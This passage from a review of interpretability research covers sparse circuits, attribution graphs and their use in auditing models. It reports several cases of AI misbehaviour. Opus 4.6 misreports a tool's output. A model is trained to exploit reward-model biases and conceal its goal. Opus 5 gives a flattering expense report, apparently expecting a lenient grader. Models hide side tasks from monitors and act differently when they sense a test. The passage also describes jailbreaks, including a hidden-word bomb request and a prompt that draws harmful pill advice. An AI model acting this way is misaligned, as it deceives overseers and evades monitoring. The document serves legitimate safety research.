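A second circuit decides whether to close one list or two nested ones. One head detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and another head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. If this is right, the model should miss the nesting in long lists, because more tokens lower the average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets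 in an earlier comment also made the sparse model close a flat list as if it were nested. These successful predictions are better evidence for this explanation than the circuit's score, because they were tested on new kinds of input and on the unpruned model.

The researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The other tasks may have circuits that are small but still hard to understand.

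### The cost of sparsity

For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. But Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge.

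Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered nonzero weights leave most of their capacity unused. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers don't expect to eliminate it, so they rule out building frontier models this way.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that restricts activity instead of weights, allowing only a few MLP neurons to be active at once. Its neurons mostly have a single meaning, and moderately wider layers can make up for extreme sparsity. Arora and colleagues found that neurons in ordinary models already give fairly small circuits, so sparse activity may require less of a change than sparse weights.

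### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the weight-sparse experiments on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was weaker. But the pruning method could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. One test counted "is" as the correct next word after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A circuit of about 30 nodes got this nonsense task right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

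Another test used sentences with two names, where the right pronoun matches the gender of the first. During pruning, the names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could produce the right pronoun by using the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero, which shows that they used this shortcut instead of the model's own method.

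Part of the problem is that removing nodes shrinks the residual stream. The model's final normalisation step then scales up what remains, so a few weak signals can look sufficient. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

These results don't show that the quotation-mark circuit is wrong. Drori set ablated nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that using averages, as the original study did, might have been more faithful. The criticism applies to the pruning, not to sparse training itself. The sixteenfold reduction still needs a stricter test, because a search that rewards small circuits may find ones the model doesn't use.

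In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single MLP weights without pruning. They removed one weight at a time, found the text where this changed the model's predictions, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One rule was that the current word is "import" or "from". To test each rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this repaired at least 75% of the damage on new text and restoring the weight everywhere else repaired at most 25%.

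About 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed reliably in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights much easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights that remain have no short description. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so some weights may have failed because their role was more abstract. A passing rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

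### Connecting sparse models to existing ones

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a set of "bridges", which translate between the two models' activity before every attention and MLP layer. They trained for accurate translation and for predictions that nearly matched the dense model's when a run started in one model and switched to the other through a bridge.

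To test this, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into a four-layer dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These two examples show that the bridges can find where the dense model represents a piece of information, but not that the dense model computes it the same way the sparse model does.

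In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added an on-off gate to each attention link between two tokens in existing models, then continued training to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and their losses rose by only 0.02 to 0.04. The OLMo run took 14 days on one H100 chip, far less than training a sparse model of that size from scratch would take.

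The circuits became smaller too. On a copying task, explaining 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer took 9 heads instead of 61. Across all the tasks, the sparse models needed 5 to 97 times fewer edges. But only about 40–50% of the most important heads for IOI and greater-than were the same as in the original GPT-2. Individual attention links overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues say they did not intend to preserve the original circuit. The smaller circuit explains the modified model, and using it to explain the original would require separate evidence.

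Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they split each weight matrix of an ordinary four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another:

weight matrix ≈ (write direction 1)(read direction 1)ᵀ + (write direction 2)(read direction 2)ᵀ + …

The pieces are trained so that only a few are needed for any given input. The model's output must also hold up when any combination of the unneeded pieces is removed, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. This guards against the kind of failure Drori found, where a convenient set of ablations makes the wrong circuit look sufficient. The resulting pieces often span several attention heads, and the researchers used them to edit how the model predicts emotions. The method has the advantage of describing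 the real model, but so far only at a very small scale.

### Every weight in a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) chose a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, small enough that they could list every connection. They used a transcoder to represent its MLP layer as 4,096 features and calculated the "virtual weight" of every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those that pass through attention. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream.

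The list has 331 million weights, of which 21 million are direct connections from 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions to 4,096 possible outputs. The full list, together with an error term for what the transcoder misses, reproduces the model's output exactly.

The residual stream has only 256 dimensions, so the list includes many interference weights, like those that complicated the map of addition features in Haiku. These weights have no useful effect and can make predictions worse. Anthropic's researchers turned to graphs of single prompts mainly to avoid them, according to *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025).

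For example, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token before the answer is "IN", and its largest direct weight to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone reading the weights from largest to smallest would therefore start with a connection that can only make the model's predictions worse.

Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output:

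effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of [(activity of source)² × p × (1 − p)]

Here p is the probability the model gives to that output. If the source has an activity of 1, a weight of 4 to an output with a probability of 0.00001 scores about 0.00008. A weight of 1 to an output with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, a thousand times as much. The larger weight scores lower because other parts of the model have already made the word it promotes very unlikely.

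Helpfulness measures whether the change is an improvement:

helpfulness = (average loss without the weight) − (average loss with it)

A positive score means the weight improves predictions. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

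The table shows that the share of weights that matter depends on the standard for mattering. The first two rows come from removing the least effective weights and measuring the loss, which was 3.38 for the full model. The other rows are estimates from testing a random sample of 7,765 weights one at a time.

| Standard | Share of weights kept | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Loss rises by about 0.01 | 30% | 99 million |
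| Loss rises by about 0.07 | 15% | 50 million |
| Keep every weight with positive average helpfulness | 47.6% | 158 million |
| Keep 99% of the total benefit | 13.6% | 45 million |
| Keep 90% of the total benefit | 2.4% | 8 million |

The estimates are less certain than the direct tests because removing many weights together may do more or less damage than their separate effects suggest. But even under the most lenient standard, almost three times as many weights remain as the original model had parameters. Keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly the original number, made the model's predictions much worse.

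Turner and colleagues suspect that this model's full list is too long to read because of the units it uses. A rule such as "a word ending is usually followed by the start of a new word" could take thousands of weights to express between individual tokens, but only a few between groups of tokens. Nobody has yet found units that make the full list short enough to read.

### What small models can say about large ones

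The sparse models show what a complete explanation of a behaviour could look like. It would cover both attention and MLP layers, go down to single weights, and predict mistakes that nobody had noticed. Researchers can use this as a standard for judging less detailed circuits in larger models. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, find recurring patterns in their circuits, and then look for the same patterns in frontier models.

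That plan depends on sparse and dense models solving problems in similar ways. The shared failure on long lists supports this, but other methods of tracking brackets could also get worse with length. Sparse and dense models also tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random seeds. This shows that they have similar abilities, but they could have these without sharing a mechanism.

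Draye and colleagues give clearer evidence that sparsity can change a model's method. They trained two tiny models to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on attention links. Both got the sums right. The sparse model first matched up the digits and then attended to the carry only when there was one, while the ordinary model spread information over all the tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 had no separate carrying step either. The penalty seems to have favoured a method that people find easier to follow, so a readable model may mislead readers about what ordinary training produces.

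Size is another obstacle. Listing every connection between the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder would give hundreds of trillions of pairs, most of them probably irrelevant. The behaviours that matter for safety are also much more complex than closing a quotation mark. In response to Gao's summary of the sparse-model paper (leogao, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons and attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

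Bridges are the most direct way to find out whether a sparse circuit also describes a dense model, but the published tests changed one signal and measured only the final output. A stronger test would change an early step in the dense model and check whether each later step changes as the sparse circuit predicts.

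## Circuits as a tool for inspecting deployed models

An incomplete circuit can still help a developer check a model before release, as long as it reveals things that would be harder to find out by testing the model's behaviour, searching its training data or reading its written reasoning.

### An answer worked out from the user's hint

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text, called a chain of thought, may not show how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. Its chain of thought gave the value as 0.8, which makes the answer exactly 4, but the true value is about 0.76, with the angle in radians.

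In the attribution graph, features for the "4" in the hint and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed a group of features for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, so Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5 moved the reply away from 0.8. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that Haiku calculated the square root of 64, as its chain of thought implied.

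The researchers then changed the answer in the hint. The chain of thought consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested on the cosine problem, but always at the right one on the square-root problem. This test needs no access to the model's internals, and it alone would have shown that the written reasoning was unreliable. The graph also shows how the model got from the hint to 0.8, although even that is easy to guess from the numbers.

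Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they had a clear idea of what they would find, so the case doesn't show that a graph would expose unfaithful reasoning nobody suspected. The graph also doesn't explain why Haiku relied on the hint, because the method holds attention fixed.

### A refusal that came late

A second case concerns a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked how to make a bomb. Haiku began to give instructions and refused only when it started a new sentence.

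Activating Haiku's features for harmful requests made it refuse immediately, whereas activating features for the word "bomb" in general raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most. This suggests that Haiku had failed to combine the hidden word with the request for instructions, rather than just failing to register the word. Behavioural tests could not easily have separated these explanations.

Much of the evidence for the rest of the account came from Haiku's output probabilities, which are available without a graph. Right after the reply had named the bomb, the chance of switching to a refusal was only about 5%. Once the reply had named the first ingredient, Haiku was very likely to finish the clause or sentence. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the pressure to write grammatical sentences had delayed the refusal.

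### A model trained with a hidden goal

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its outputs. If the scores have biases, the language model can learn to exploit them. Samuel Marks, who also led the work on sparse feature circuits, and other researchers deliberately trained a model to do this. Its training data included invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They rewarded the model for satisfying some of these biases, and it began to satisfy others too. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it hid its motives when asked.

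Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model. They used only pre-training text, which included the invented documents but no conversations between a user and an assistant. One feature responded almost exclusively to text about the biases. Yet it was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic. When they removed the conversation format from the same questions, it was active in only one, a request for a poem.

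They then traced three of the model's odd behaviours and suppressed the features related to the biases:

- After writing a poem, the model often added a rhyme about the poem itself, although nobody had trained it to do so. Suppressing the features cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.
- After a list of law schools, 42% of continuations told the user to call 9-1-1 about crimes and 56% encouraged the user to vote. With the features suppressed, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.
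- When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly, and features for herbs and other cooking topics promoted the answer more strongly. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

Training had rewarded the model for adding chocolate to recipes. The soup graph suggests that this created a direct habit as well as strengthening the general goal. Removing only the goal might leave the habit in place, and the word "Chocolate" alone doesn't show which of them produced it.

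The model's behaviour would have revealed that something was wrong, since it ended a list of law schools with advice to call 9-1-1. The graphs are better evidence that the odd behaviours had a shared cause. But Lindsey and colleagues already knew the goal, which made features for it much easier to recognise. In a blind test that Marks and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of four teams uncovered the goal without tracing a circuit. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

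### Harmful medical advice in Llama

Arora and colleagues used ADAG, their system for grouping and describing neurons, to study a jailbreak that an earlier project had found automatically. In the prompt, the user complains about "ridiculous" advice, mentions five pills left over from breakfast and says there is no time to check which to take. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes recommends taking all five at once. The earlier project also tested 150 variants of the prompt, and the rate of harmful advice ranged from 0% to 88.5% depending on the wording.

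Arora and colleagues traced a circuit for each variant, starting from the last token before the reply, and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then set each group's activity to zero or doubled it on the original prompt, generated 50 replies, and had another model judge them. Without these changes, the judge rated 28% of replies harmful. The earlier project had reported 5.5% for the same prompt, but with a different judge. The table gives the results for five groups.

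| ADAG's label | Neurons | Harmful replies with the group at zero | Harmful replies with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups did what the researchers expected. The "pills safety redirect" group is active on the word "pills" and seems to steer the model towards caution. The other is active on "ridiculous" and promotes the harmful advice. Their contributions correlated with the rate of harmful advice across the variants, at −0.70 and 0.71 respectively. The effect of removing the first group is probably somewhat overstated, because 21% of the replies became incoherent, compared with 5% normally.

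The last two labels are misleading. Removing the group that supposedly deflects unsafe requests eliminated harmful advice, when it should have made such advice more common. Removing the "unsafe pill advice framing" group doubled the rate of harmful advice instead of lowering it. An auditor who relied on these labels without running the interventions would have been wrong about both groups.

Behavioural tests had already revealed the jailbreak and shown how much the wording mattered. Replacing "ridiculous" and "pills" one at a time could probably also have shown that those words were important. The tracing adds a set of 13 neurons that a developer could monitor or adjust. The value of identifying these neurons depends on whether they also promote caution on other medical questions, which experiments on a single prompt can't establish.

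### Attribution graphs in release assessments

AI developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's cards contain some of the most detailed examples of interpretability in release assessments. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) lists interpretability audits among the new elements in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The main finding that Anthropic later recalled from that work was that features related to being tested had become much more active on alignment evaluations during training. This finding came from examining features rather than graphs.

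In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 reported two uses of attribution graphs. In the first, Opus 4.6 called a software tool that returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but told the user that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose.

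The graph supported a more innocent explanation. The model had already worked out the right answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. An "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result promoted the wrong answer, but an "ends in 91" feature from that earlier point had a stronger effect on the output. The model therefore seems to have made the false report because it attended to the wrong place in the conversation.

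However, the deception features became active only after the model had written 491. When the researchers had Opus 4.6 generate the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concluded that the model had not planned to deceive but recognised afterwards that its answer was misleading. The card reports no test in which the researchers suppressed either number feature. A simple behavioural check would be to repeat the task with problems too hard for the model to solve in advance. If the explanation is right, the model should then report the tool's answer.

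The second use concerned "answer thrashing", where the model switched repeatedly between two answers during training. In one example, it kept calculating that the area of a triangle was 24 but writing 48. The training data wrongly listed 48 as the answer, so the model had received more reward for writing it. The graph traced "48" to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised the answer. Checking the training data could have revealed the error, but the graph helps confirm that the error was why the model kept writing 48.

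Neither graph appears to have changed a release decision. Anthropic says that none of the increases in misaligned behaviour it found in Opus 4.6 affected its deployment assessment. The graphs explained behaviour that other tests had already found.

Anthropic's later cards put more emphasis on other methods. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on Claude Mythos Preview, describes sparse autoencoder features selected by their estimated effect on the output. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make that model generally available and attributed the decision to the model's capabilities, not to anything found in its internals. Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses of Mythos 5 indicated the model was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive as it took them.

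Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes a section on analysing the model's internals. The section relies on a tool that translates activations into plain language, but the section doesn't mention attribution graphs.

### Tracing only what training changed

A developer releasing an updated model may care most about what the latest training changed. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, introduced a method that traces only this difference. They keep each MLP layer of the original model and train a small transcoder, called an adapter, to supply what is missing:

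new model's MLP output ≈ original MLP's output + adapter's output

The researchers applied this to two pairs of models, one pair with about 7 billion parameters per model and the other with about 32 billion. In each pair, further training had turned an ordinary model into a reasoning model, which writes long chains of thought before answering. The adapters had between 0.1 and 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 in a typical transcoder.

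The baseline for the adapters was a hybrid with the reasoning model's attention layers and the original MLP layers. In the smaller pair, the hybrid's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 28.5% of tokens. Adding an adapter cut this to between 9.2% and 13.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the MLP layers on the same data reached 8.5%, so the adapters captured most of what they could have learned from that data.

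About 48% of the adapter's features looked like those of any language model, 37% concerned technical subjects, and only 9% related directly to reasoning behaviour. A language model sorted the features into these groups, so the percentages are approximate. Adding or removing the reasoning features mainly changed the length of answers, while the other features had more effect on accuracy relative to length.

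Hu and colleagues used attribution graphs to study why reasoning models so often write "Wait" and reconsider. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had written about 1,100 tokens and correctly concluded that the answer was 70, but its most likely next word was still "Wait". The graph showed two main groups of adapter features behind this prediction. One group promoted words of hesitation, and the other responded to the fixed formatting around the user's question. The "70" made no meaningful contribution, and the graph showed no sign of adapter features that checked the answer or represented doubt.

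The changes that training made to the MLP layers therefore seem to trigger hesitation almost as a reflex. The reasoning model may still check its work, either in the original MLP layers or through any changes to attention, which the adapter doesn't explain.

The researchers identified 5,623 features in the two groups, about 2.5% of the total. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. Accuracy fell on only one of four benchmarks, a set of difficult competition problems, where it dropped from 26% to 20%. Adding both groups to the hybrid restored the full rate of "wait", while adding either alone had little effect. Removing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect than removing the 5,623.

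These results are from the adapter's version of the model. When Hu and colleagues partly subtracted the same features from the actual reasoning model, its answers also became shorter, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. The graph gives useful evidence on whether training taught the model to check its work or just to hesitate. Counting how often the model writes "wait" would not show this, and neither would blocking the word, though blocking it might also shorten the answers.

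### The cost of reading a graph

Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, an experienced researcher can spot key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours. Testing that picture takes longer. Reading 1,000 graphs at one to two hours each would take roughly six months to a year of full-time work, and most of them would probably give little insight.

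Much of this time goes into grouping and naming features. The method that Patel and colleagues used on questions about capitals automates this step. They also compared it with human annotation on 15 graphs from Gemma-2 2B.

In one test, a language model had to pick which of ten features belonged to a group, given the group's description. It was right 67% of the time for human-made groups and 83% for automatic groups of a similar size, compared with 10% by chance. In another test, it had to identify which texts activated a group's features, and it scored about 82% for both kinds of group, compared with 50% by chance. The automatic groups are therefore at least as easy to recognise from their descriptions as the human-made ones. They can still be wrong about the mechanism, as the method's failure on arithmetic and ADAG's misleading labels show.

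Patel and colleagues also tried an open-ended search. They annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 select ten for people to review. The researchers found two of the ten interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and Gemma went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". In the other, several Academy Award categories were competing completions of a sentence.

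Neither finding concerns safety, but the search shows that automation can cut the number of graphs someone has to read from 1,000 to ten. It doesn't show how many of the 990 unread graphs were interesting. Safety auditors would need to know that, and could perhaps estimate it by planting known problems in the set and counting how many the search finds.

### Long contexts and agents

The published case studies mostly use short prompts, while deployed models often work as agents, taking many steps and reading long documents. Haiku's largest transcoder has 235 active features per token, so a 100-token prompt has about 23,500 active features and a 10,000-token transcript has about 2.35 million. Edges connect pairs of features, so the number of possible edges grows by a factor of roughly 10,000. Pruning makes the graph easier to read, but the software must first calculate which parts matter.

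A more basic problem is that each graph explains one token and treats everything written before it as given. An agent might delete a file because of a plan it wrote an hour earlier. A graph for the deletion command could trace it back to that plan, but explaining the plan would take another graph, and the plan might depend on earlier steps. Researchers also have to know which token to trace. In the Opus 4.6 case, they could start from 491 because testing had already revealed the false report.

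Adapters make long texts easier to handle because few of their features are active. This helps explain how Hu and colleagues could trace a word that appeared 1,100 tokens into an answer. But the reasoning model's answers to the hardest problems averaged about 13,000 tokens, and each token would need its own graph.

### Probes, plain-language descriptions and written reasoning

When researchers already know which property they are looking for, training a probe usually takes fewer resources than tracing a circuit. A probe needs only examples with and without the property, and developers can run it on every conversation. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes detected harmful intent better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar data. But this comparison tested features as detectors, which is not the purpose of attribution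 graphs. A probe can show that a model represents harmful intent but not how that representation affects its answer.

Researchers can also change a concept in the model without tracing a circuit. Anthropic found a direction in Opus 4.6's activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations. When it was suppressed, the model said less often that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly through cooperation with misuse. This result may matter more for a release assessment than either attribution graph, because it suggests that ordinary tests make the model look somewhat safer than it is.

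Plain-language descriptions come closer to doing what circuits do, since they can also reveal things nobody was looking for. The Opus 4.6 card describes results from an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to describe its internal activity in words. On the triangle problem, the oracle produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48" from a token in the question. Like the graph, this supports the conclusion that the model had memorised the answer, and it takes much less work to read. On the false tool report, the oracle described the model as deceptive after the model had written 491, but only the graph showed where 491 had come from.

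These descriptions can be wrong in their details. When the researchers applied the oracle to the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its output correctly indicated that a rabbit was coming. But the output also misquoted the line and included a guess that the text came from a casual blog written between 2015 and 2020. A reader can't easily tell which parts of such a description reflect the model's activity and which are made up.

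The tool used for Opus 5, called a natural language autoencoder, gives similar descriptions. Anthropic had another Claude model search these descriptions for differences between Opus 5's internal activity and its visible reasoning. In one task, Opus 5 was checking expenses and found that it might count a receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The descriptions at the same point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although the task had not mentioned a grader. The final report counted the receipt twice without noting the overlap.

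A reader could have spotted the missing note by comparing the written reasoning with the report, but not the possible reason for it. Still, the description doesn't prove that expecting a lenient grader caused the omission. Proving that would require an intervention, and tracing a circuit could help identify what to change.

Reading the chain of thought takes the least work of these methods and can work well. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on tasks where its instructions included a harmful side task that it had to hide from a monitor. In one set of software tasks, the monitor was another Claude model that read the full transcript, including the reasoning. Opus 5 completed the side task undetected less than 1% of the time. But it had been told to hide the side task, so its reasoning may have been more revealing than that of a model with its own motives. The cosine problem shows that written reasoning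 can also mislead on an ordinary task.

### Is the bottom-up search worthwhile?

In their contribution to the report on open replications, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare interpretability to biology, where work spans many levels, from molecules to ecosystems, and careful observation often comes before theory. They see attribution graphs as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test with interventions, probes or other targeted methods. They also give behavioural experiments a large role, saying that these led to the discovery of unfaithful chains of thought and several other important phenomena.

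The argument for tracing circuits without first choosing a hypothesis is that people may not guess the right one. A probe can test whether Haiku plans its rhymes, but only if someone has thought of that possibility. Lindsey and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models become more capable and their mechanisms harder to predict. They say that many of their own findings surprised them, though they had not written down their predictions in advance.

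They are much more cautious about using graphs to declare a model safe. They say there is a "very significant likelihood" that the method would miss an important computation, partly because error nodes hide some of the mechanism. A search that finds nothing wrong should therefore reduce concern only slightly. A graph that reveals a problem is more useful, because researchers can test what it shows. One example is the refusal feature behind Haiku's wrong answers to people who stated a harmful purpose.

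Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the bottom-up approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, which people understand through large-scale patterns rather than by tracking every molecule. They think a very large model's mechanisms may have no short explanation. They would rather start with high-level properties, such as how a model represents honesty, and study how to measure and control them.

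The evidence supports part of this criticism. Anthropic learned something important about Opus 4.6 by suppressing one direction that represents being tested, without explaining the mechanism. But the false tool report is a counterexample, because high-level features for deception suggested a lie, while the graph pointed to a different cause.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, now starts from specific safety problems, tries the simplest methods first and measures progress on tasks with a clear result. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes this shift away from the team's earlier ambition to fully reverse-engineer models. Under this approach, circuits remain an option when simpler methods can't answer the question, but a more complete circuit is no longer a goal in itself.
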